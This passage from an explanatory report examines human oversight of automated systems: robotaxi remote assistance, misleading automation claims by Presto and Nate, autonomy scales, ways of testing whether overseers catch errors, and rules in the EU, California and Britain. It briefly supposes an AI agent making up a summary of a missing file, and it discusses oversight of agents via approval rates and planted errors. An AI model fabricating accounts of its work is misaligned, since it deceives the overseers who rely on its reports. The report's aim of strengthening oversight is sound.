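A complete set of help rates still wouldn't show which company's vehicles were the most autonomous. Suppose two hypothetical fleets each drive a million miles and request help once every 100 miles. Fleet A's requests are about routine matters, such as whether the cabin is clean or whether to wait behind a delivery van. Fleet B's are only about dangerous ones, such as whether a light is red or a school bus is loading. In both fleets, people answer 1% of the requests incorrectly.

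| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 100 |
| Usual result of a wrong answer | A delay or a dirty seat | The car passes a red light or a loading bus |
| If nobody answers | The trip is a little slower or less pleasant | The car has to stop or guess |

Fleets A and B have the same help rate, but Fleet A makes all its safety judgements itself, while Fleet B relies on people for some of the most important ones.

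Fleet A could halve its help rate by no longer asking about the cabin, but a lower rate could make Fleet B more dangerous. Suppose Fleet B halves its rate by letting the software guess in 5,000 cases, and the software is right 80% of the time. The software then makes 1,000 mistakes, and people make another 50 in the cases that still reach them, so total mistakes rise from 100 to 1,050. Koopman warns in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that measuring requests works against safety if a company is under pressure to reduce them.

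The choice of unit also changes the impression a rate gives. Suppose a taxi averages 25 mph and requests help once every 100 miles, or every four hours. If each request takes ten seconds, people are helping for about 0.07% of that time. If the average trip is five miles, one trip in 20 includes a request. A company could advertise that its taxis drive without help more than 99.9% of the time, while a critic could point out that 5% of the same taxis' trips involve human help.

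These problems don't justify keeping the rate secret. If the streets and the rules for asking for help stay the same, a falling rate is good evidence of better software. A very high rate would show that people were doing much of the work. Waymo's published staffing already rules out the most extreme suspicions, since 70 assistants can spend at most about 1.8 minutes on the average ride.

### Five facts behind a claim

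Judging a claim of autonomy requires knowing the system's task, the conditions it works in, how often people help it, what those people decide, and what happens without their help. Most of this information is public for Waymo's taxis.

| Fact | What is publicly known about Waymo's taxis |
|---|---|
| Task | Carrying passengers, with software doing the steering, braking and acceleration |
| Conditions | Service areas in six American cities as of February 2026 |
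| Help rate | Unpublished, though falling per mile according to Waymo |
| What the help decides | Matters such as which lane is closed, whether a school bus has its signals on, and whether the cabin is clean |
| What happens without it | The car often works out the answer or pulls over, but some cars waited at dark junctions in the December 2025 power cut |

A company can need remote staff to run its service without needing them for basic safety. Markey's office notes that several companies' cars pull over if they lose contact with their staff, and takes this as a sign that the cars depend on them. The cars do depend on people to finish some trips, but a car that can reliably stop in a safe place doesn't depend on a person to avoid a crash. Zoox, for instance, states that its vehicles can pull over without remote help, but also that it may offer fewer taxis when its remote staff are too busy.

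A good claim about autonomy could be short. A hypothetical taxi company might write that its cars carry passengers on city streets in dry weather and ask a person for help once every 200 miles. One answer in ten changes the car's plan, and one in 50 concerns a traffic signal or a school bus. If nobody answers within 30 seconds, the car parks, and in 3% of those cases it blocks a lane. Passengers and cities would learn what they want to know from this description, so nobody would need to argue about whether to call the taxis "fully autonomous".

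### When hidden labour made a claim misleading

Presto Voice, a product of the American restaurant technology company Presto Automation, took orders at drive-through restaurants. The company published a figure that appeared to show how often the product needed human help, but the figure left out most of that help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, described the case in its order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

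Presto began installing units with its own speech recognition in September 2022. The software turned customers' words into text, and workers in countries such as the Philippines and India had to read the text and enter every order. The system then read a confirmation to the customer. A more advanced version, on trial from June 2023, still needed a person for about 70% of orders.

Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto nevertheless claimed in five filings that the product eliminated human order taking. It also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. The rate covered only interventions by restaurant staff, not those by the workers abroad. If restaurant staff stepped in for 50 of 1,000 orders, the rate would be 95% even if the workers abroad entered all 1,000.

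A restaurant owner might reasonably want to know how often their own staff had to step in. Investors would also want to know how many other workers the company was paying. In January 2023 a Presto executive objected that the company was promoting its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its filings only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. By then the "non-intervention" rate averaged 85% across the restaurants that used Presto's own technology, so the earlier figure was too high for most of them even by Presto's definition.

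The SEC also found that Presto had misled investors about earlier units, which ran on another company's technology. In January 2025 it ordered Presto to stop violating the securities laws. Presto agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. The order imposed no fine (Perera, 2025, *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*). The SEC took into account the company's finances, its cooperation and the changes it had made. A week before the order, Presto (2025) announced the sale of its assets to a group of investors.

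The allegations about Nate, a shopping app, are more serious. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed purchases on retail websites without human intervention, except in some "edge cases". According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025), the real automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Prosecutors allege that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand, and that Saniger's claims helped him raise more than $40 million. He allegedly restricted access to the internal display of the automation rate and told staff that the data were a trade secret.

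The prosecutors charged Saniger with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. Leiva (2025) reports that the SEC filed a parallel case the same day, 9 April 2025. These are accusations, and the law presumes Saniger innocent unless a court finds him guilty. Some of the evidence was already public. Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* cites a 2022 press report in which sources said that between 60% and 100% of purchases were handled manually during 2021. The lower figure may reflect simple programs that, according to prosecutors, Nate's engineers built in autumn 2021 to complete some purchases.

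Several driverless car companies also call their help rates trade secrets or confidential, but their situation differs from Nate's. Waymo publicly described its remote assistance in 2024, and its staff couldn't drive 3,000 cars by hand. If the prosecutors are right, people did nearly all of the task that Nate credited to AI. Both cases show that outsiders can't rely on a company's summary of its own automation, particularly if the company is raising money and hasn't explained whose work the figure includes.

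### Claims about AI research

The same five facts are useful for judging claims that AI can do AI research, where people also supervise much of the work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI adds that people still set its research priorities.

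This claim includes its task and some of its conditions, and the word "intern" suggests supervision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range still needed human intervention. An intervention might be a one-word approval or a correction that rescued the whole project, and these would imply very different levels of autonomy.

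The figure also leaves out failures. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 60, and people intervene in 33 of the successes, or 55%. The agents then completed 27 of the 100 tasks without help. If they had succeeded at 90 tasks and needed help with the same 55%, they would have completed about 40 without help. A reader needs the success rate as well as the help rate to tell these cases apart.

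In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, so "led" doesn't mean that it worked alone. The figure doesn't show how often people corrected Claude or what would have happened if they hadn't. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings.

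A share like this can rise because the AI takes over people's work or because it does additional work. Suppose a laboratory has 100 projects and its AI leads one. The AI then becomes cheap enough to run 34 small experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, and it leads all of them. If the laboratory counts every project equally, the AI now leads 35 of 134, or 26%, but people still lead the same 99. The new experiments are real research, but the AI has not taken over any of the researchers' old work. A breakdown by type and size of project would show which had happened.

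### Levels for AI agents

Several researchers have proposed scales of autonomy for software agents. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and work together |
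| 3 | Consultant | The agent takes the lead and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch or switch it off |

The scale shows what a product requires of its user, which a word like "autonomous" doesn't. But it measures how a developer has arranged the work, not how well the agent does it. An agent that fails half its tasks without ever asking for help could be at Level 5, while a far more capable one that requests approval before each payment would be at Level 4. A single agent can also work at several levels. The bookkeeper's agent might search records at Level 5 and delete them at Level 4.

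The numbers on different scales also don't match. At level 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer only suggests an option. An SAE Level 4 vehicle does all the driving within its domain, while an agent at Level 4 of the scale discussed here still has an approver. On the scale in Anthropic's index, AL4 is work that Claude leads. Any report that a system has "reached Level 4" therefore has to name the scale.

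An older argument casts doubt on all scales that assign a machine a single level of autonomy. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and David Woods argue that no machine or person is competent at every task in every situation. Even a simple machine can seem autonomous if its task and surroundings are narrow enough. A washing machine, for example, can finish a cycle without help, but it will also wash a passport left in a pocket. On this view, autonomy describes how a machine handles a particular task in a particular setting, and it can change when either does.

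The word "autonomous" is still useful if it is tied to stated conditions, as engineers do with strength. They describe a bridge as strong enough for a stated load rather than for every possible load. Similarly, a taxi can be autonomous on a dry main road and need a person two streets away, where a crew is repairing a water main.

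## How are these arrangements tested, and what do rules require?

If a taxi company promises that its cars will park when a question goes unanswered for 30 seconds, an engineer can test the claim by sending a question from a car, withholding the answer and timing the car's response. Most claims about human direction are harder to test because they concern a person and a machine working together. The assistant in Austin had presumably passed Waymo's tests, and the taxi's software had correctly stopped for the school bus, but together they produced an illegal manoeuvre.

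### What a proper test measures

Testers first need to know whether the system asks for help when it should. They need cases where the right choice is known, including ordinary ones where asking would waste somebody's time. Suppose a fleet crosses 10,000 junctions and needs help at 100 of them. It asks at 150 junctions, including 80 of the 100 where it needs help. Under HiL-Bench's Ask-F1 score, recall is 80% and precision is 53%. The most dangerous cases are the 20 junctions where the cars needed help and drove on without it. These don't appear in the request log, so testers have to find them by reviewing drives in which the software reported no difficulty.

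An average alone does not show how long cars wait for answers. If 95 requests take five seconds each and five take ten minutes each, the average is about 35 seconds, but no car waited close to 35 seconds. A company should therefore also report how long its slowest 5% or 1% of answers took. It should separately count requests that the software resolved while it waited, because including them as quick answers would make the staff look faster than they are.

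Accuracy has to be measured separately for each type of question, because an assistant who is right 99% of the time overall may have answered thousands of questions about dirty seats and only four about school buses. Rare types of question also need large tests. If assistants answer n test questions without an error, their true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A perfect score on 300 school-bus questions is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 1%.

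Some wrong answers will get through, so testers should measure how many the software catches. They can do this by deliberately giving it wrong answers in simulation or on a closed track. If people answer 20 of 1,000 requests incorrectly and the software rejects 15 of those answers, it acts on the other five. The test should include false facts, such as "the signals are off", as well as paths that run into an obstacle, because the software's success at rejecting those paths is weak evidence that it will catch other errors.

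Testers should compare the results of the system alone, people alone, and the two together on the same cases. Suppose the software alone chooses correctly in 900 of 1,000 recorded scenes, people alone in 940, and the two together in 920. The company could truthfully report that human help had prevented 20 mistakes. But the two together made 20 more mistakes than people alone, which suggests that the software asks the wrong questions or rejects good answers. This comparison doesn't work when the software needs permission. If only the owner of a database may authorise a deletion, the software has no correct choice to make alone.

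### Useless oversight with a 97% approval rate

Counting approvals is much easier than any of this, but it can be very misleading. In an invented example, an agent asks each of three clerks to approve the same 1,000 payments, 30 of which would go to the wrong account. One clerk checks every payment, another has stopped reading and rejects 30 at random to look diligent, and the third approves everything.

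| Clerk | Payments approved | Wrong payments stopped | Good payments blocked | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every payment | 97% | 30 of 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects at random | 97% | About 1 of 30 | About 29 | 94% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 of 30 | 0 | 97% |

The first two clerks have the same approval rate, though one stops every wrong payment and the other stops almost none. Overall accuracy doesn't help much either, since the clerk who approves everything is right 97% of the time. A better test compares the share of wrong payments each clerk rejects with the share of good ones. The careful clerk rejects 100% of wrong payments and 0% of good ones, while the random clerk rejects 3% of each, so a rejection from the random clerk gives no information about whether the payment was wrong.

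The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users therefore can't show which clerk they resemble. A company can calculate the two shares only if it knows which requests were harmful, and in ordinary work it usually doesn't.

### Planting errors

A company knows which errors it has planted, so it can check whether people catch them. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and suggest that someone who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Airports similarly project images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags to see whether screeners notice. A company running this test with an agent would have to intercept the planted command before it ran, while a taxi company could show an assistant a recording that isn't connected to any car.

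Detecting a gradual decline takes many planted errors. If overseers catch 80% of them in spring and 70% in autumn, the company needs roughly 300 in each period to have a good chance of distinguishing the drop from random variation. That is feasible for a pool of assistants but not for one programmer.

Tests with too many planted errors may overstate how many errors people would catch at work, because people find common targets more easily than rare ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Laboratory tests in which half of an agent's answers are wrong, like the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, may have this problem.

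Companies can also watch for warning signs that are easier to track. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether overseers spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, whether they review complicated actions as quickly as simple ones, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each of these has a possible innocent explanation. For example, a clerk may be faster because she has learned where to look, and may reject less because the agent has improved. Planted errors can show whether she has instead become less careful.

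The same method works on agents. Testers can delete a file and then ask an agent to summarise it, to see whether the agent reports that the file is missing or makes up a summary.

### Surges, broken connections and logged sessions

Planted errors show how people perform on an ordinary day, but not in a surge of requests like the one during the San Francisco power cut. A company can simulate a surge by replaying real requests at two, four or eight times the normal rate, with its usual number of staff. The useful results are how long the slowest requests wait, how many cars stand still, and whether people make more mistakes when they hurry. The test should include calls from the emergency services, and many requests should arrive together about the same problem, as they did in December.

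The timing of the break matters most when testing a lost connection. Testers can cut the link before the car sends its question, while it waits for an answer, and halfway through a manoeuvre that a person has proposed. They should record whether and where the car stops. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that companies assume a car can reach a safe stopping place without the help it has just lost, and these tests would check that assumption.

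A slow connection can be worse than a broken one, because the assistant may not notice that the picture is old. Zoox wrote to the senator that its taxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the person had seen stale video. Testers could check this by delaying the assistant's video by five seconds and moving an obstacle into the proposed path during the delay. They should repeat the test with a traffic light that changes during the delay, because the software may be less able to detect that the guidance is out of date.

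Reviewing logged sessions provides evidence from real work. A second person looks at what the first saw and answers the same question without knowing the first answer, which might influence theirs. If the two disagree, a third can check what happened next. The second person must see only what the assistant could see at the time, since anyone who knows that children were crossing will find the bus's lights obvious. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing a software agent's account of its work with the raw record of its actions, because a reviewer who reads only the account can't discover what it leaves out.

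### What a "stoppage event" reveals

Outsiders can't run most of these tests, so they depend on what companies report. One of the few official measures related to human help is the stoppage event, which the CPUC in California defines as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which an automated vehicle "cannot proceed" without outside assistance. The 1,593 long stops that Waymo reported for the power cut were stoppage events.

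The time limit is easy to apply but doesn't account for how much a stop disrupts traffic. Suppose the cars in one fleet make 500 stops of 110 seconds each at busy junctions. The fleet records no stoppage events, although its cars block traffic for more than 15 hours in total. A second fleet records ten events because its cars stop beside the kerb ten times for three minutes each, inconveniencing nobody. Waymo notes that its own count includes cars its staff retrieved from places out of the flow of traffic.

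The measure also does not show whether the help was good. An assistant who gives a wrong answer in ten seconds prevents a stoppage event, while taking two and a half minutes to answer carefully may cause one. A regulator that judged companies by this number alone would reward hurried answers.

In September 2024, before the CPUC adopted the definition, Waymo objected that only an expert review of each stop could settle whether the car needed help. The objection is correct, because a log shows that a car stopped, received an answer and drove on, but not what it would have done without the answer. The car might have resolved the problem by itself a second later.

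However, the CPUC could estimate how common unnecessary help is without being certain about each stop, by having independent experts review a random sample. If they examined 200 of the 1,593 stops and judged that help was necessary in 120, the estimated share for all the stops would be about 60%, give or take six percentage points. That would mean the car needed help in roughly 850 to 1,060 stops. At ten minutes a stop, the review would take about 33 hours. A company could also run an experiment by withholding answers to a random selection of requests from cars parked safely at the kerb and counting how many of the cars manage alone. It couldn't do this with cars in a live lane, so the result might not apply there.

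When Waymo released the figures for the power cut, it reserved the right to keep the stoppage data in its quarterly reports confidential, so the public may not see future counts. Even if they are published, readers couldn't compare one quarter with another without the number of miles or trips.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. The requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those used by employers to select job applicants and those that serve as safety components in certain products. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market (such as a company that builds software for ranking applicants), from the deployer, who uses it (such as an employer).

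Under paragraph 1 of *Article 14*, as reproduced by the European Commission, providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight therefore does not replace those requirements, which include risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025).

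Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The article doesn't prescribe any tests, so the last column below gives examples of suitable ones.

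| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | A test that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Plant faults and count how many they notice |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Compare their decisions with and without a wrong suggestion |
| 4(c) | Interpret its output correctly | Ask what a displayed score means for a particular case |
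| 4(d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Check whether they overrule wrong output under a normal workload |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Press the stop button at awkward moments and see what state it ends in |

Paragraph 5, the most specific, covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, though a false match in those fields can do great harm.

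Paragraph 4 is weak because it requires only that overseers be "enabled" to do their job. A provider could supply a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and the overseer might still miss most of the errors. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but competent people miss errors too. A regulator who checks only for the manual and the button will not learn how many harmful outputs overseers stop.

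*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that better systems are harder to supervise, because people trust an accurate system more and then notice fewer of its failures. It also argues that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such problems. The claim that Article 14 doesn't acknowledge them is too strong, because clause 4(b) names automation bias. The rest of the criticism has more force, because an overseer can know that people over-rely on machines and still not know which of 200 outputs is wrong.

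None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of national bodies to assess compliance. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that plans to release a hiring system in early 2028 therefore has a reason to release it in November 2027.

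Article 14 also has less direct effect on this report's main examples than readers might expect. The bookkeeper's agent probably isn't high-risk, since merging customer records isn't among the listed uses. Cars come under separate EU vehicle law, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law. The Omnibus gave similar treatment to machinery, including many industrial robots. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

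### Rules for driverless vehicles

California has gone further with rules specific to remote staff. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, which a briefing by the California State Assembly (2026) calls the most significant update since the department first allowed driverless testing in April 2018. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the regulations set licensing, permit and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants, so a company can't avoid the standards by calling its staff assistants. Some provisions took effect immediately, and others phase in later.

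Companies must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their hardware, software and operations are safe. Remote assistance is part of operations, so a convincing safety case would need to include evidence about it. The required test miles won't provide much of that evidence. A company must complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing for cars and other light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones. If a car asks for help every 200 miles, and one request in 50 concerns a traffic signal or a school bus, then 50,000 miles produce 250 requests, only five of them about these dangerous situations. The company would have to rely on simulations and recorded scenes for the rest of its evidence.

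Several of the rules respond to problems like those in San Francisco. One sets the 30-second limit for answering emergency workers' calls. Another lets local officials temporarily close an area to driverless vehicles, and a company then has two minutes to direct its vehicles out. Officials could test this with a drill, but they should time the cars' departure as well as the company's order, because a car waiting at a dark junction for an assistant's answer may still be there long after the order arrives.

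The DMV now collects data on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles driven. What a company must report depends on its permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless vehicle break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, speeds, locations or operating weather. These powers could help after an incident like the one in Austin, but a notice records what the car did, so the DMV would have to ask the company whether a person had told the car to do it.

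There were no federal standards for remote assistance when Markey's office published its report. The office urged policymakers to set "clear safety benchmarks" before the companies expand, but it didn't propose a maximum delay, waiting time or error rate. Federal regulators require companies to report certain crashes, but the taxi in Austin hit nothing, so a wrong answer like that one can be missing from the crash data.

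Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines autonomy partly by human involvement. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment in the vehicle controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. A taxi isn't driving autonomously if a remote supervisor is watching the road, ready to brake, but it may be if it occasionally requests help identifying a closed lane. In Koopman's terms, the Act excludes a supervisor but seems to allow a decider.

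The Act also provides for licensed operators, who are responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys without a person in charge on board. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Much of the detail depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government announced that it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

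Two voluntary documents cover some of the same topics. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practice on remote assistance was used by the auditors of Waymo's programme. BSI Flex 1887, from the British Standards Institution, is a guide to human factors in remote operation. Neither is legally binding unless a regulator adopts it or a contract requires it.

Standards may even define the same term differently. Shi and colleagues point out that BSI Flex 1887 defines a remote driver as somebody outside the vehicle, while SAE J3016 also allows for one inside it, provided that the person isn't in the driver's seat or using the built-in controls. An employee who steers from the back seat with a tablet would be a remote driver under SAE J3016 but not under BSI Flex 1887, so two companies could do the same thing and report different amounts of remote driving.

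### Can a rule requiring oversight make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy researcher Ben Green, examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may overrule it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. All assume that people can do the job the policy gives them. Green reviews evidence that people mostly can't, because they follow wrong advice and overrule good advice.

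Green argues that such policies are ineffective and can also legitimise a flawed system. Suppose a welfare office wants to buy fraud-detection software that wrongly accuses many claimants. The public would probably object if the software acted alone, so the office promises that an official will make the final decision, and buys it. The official then approves nearly every flag, and when a family loses its income by mistake, the office blames the official instead of whoever chose the software.

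Green proposes replacing this with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public must then have a chance to review that justification, and the agency may adopt the system only after democratic approval. In the example, the welfare office would have to show that its officials catch wrongful flags before buying the system.

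One reply is that officials who decide without an algorithm also make mistakes, so rejecting it doesn't remove error. That is a good reason to compare how the person and the system perform together with how each performs alone, and Green's first stage would require much the same evidence. A more serious difficulty is that evidence goes out of date. If a supplier updates its model every month, results from the old version may not apply to the new one, but an agency can't hold a public review each time. The agency would need a threshold for deciding which changes require a new test.

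Green's argument also fits some forms of human direction better than others, because he writes about officials who check a machine's judgement of people. A remote assistant who tells a driverless taxi how long a lane will be closed supplies a fact, and the taxi would do worse without it. But when a company relies on assistants to recognise a school bus's signals, Green is right to demand evidence beforehand. California's safety case comes close to meeting this demand, although officials rather than the public approve the permit.

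In its study of how people use agents, Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate particular ways of working, such as human approval of every action. It says such a rule would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that policymakers should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic bases this partly on its finding that experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often.

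Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells agents that are more useful when they stop less often. Its data also don't show how many mistakes the experienced users missed. But the experiment in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands and the research on repeated medical alerts also support the case against requiring approval for every action. Article 14 is compatible with Anthropic's position because it requires oversight in proportion to risk and prescribes a fixed procedure only for biometric identification.

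The best reply is that a vague rule is hard to enforce. An inspector can easily check whether an agent asked before each action, but "in a position to intervene" could describe almost anyone with a stop button, so a company could claim to comply even if its users had stopped watching. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar complaint about existing governance frameworks, which list what overseers must do but rarely address whether they realistically can.

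A narrower mandate could avoid both problems. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, so a rule requiring approval for those alone would interrupt people for about eight of every 1,000 actions rather than all of them. But it can be hard to decide what counts as irreversible. Deleting a file can be undone if there is a backup, but the agent may not know whether one exists.

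Regulators could also set a required result and let the company choose how to achieve it. A rule might require overseers to catch at least 80% of serious planted errors in tests that an independent auditor designs and changes regularly. Anthropic's users could then keep their automatic approvals if they still caught enough of the errors. Green's welfare office couldn't defend its software merely by pointing to the official who signs the forms.
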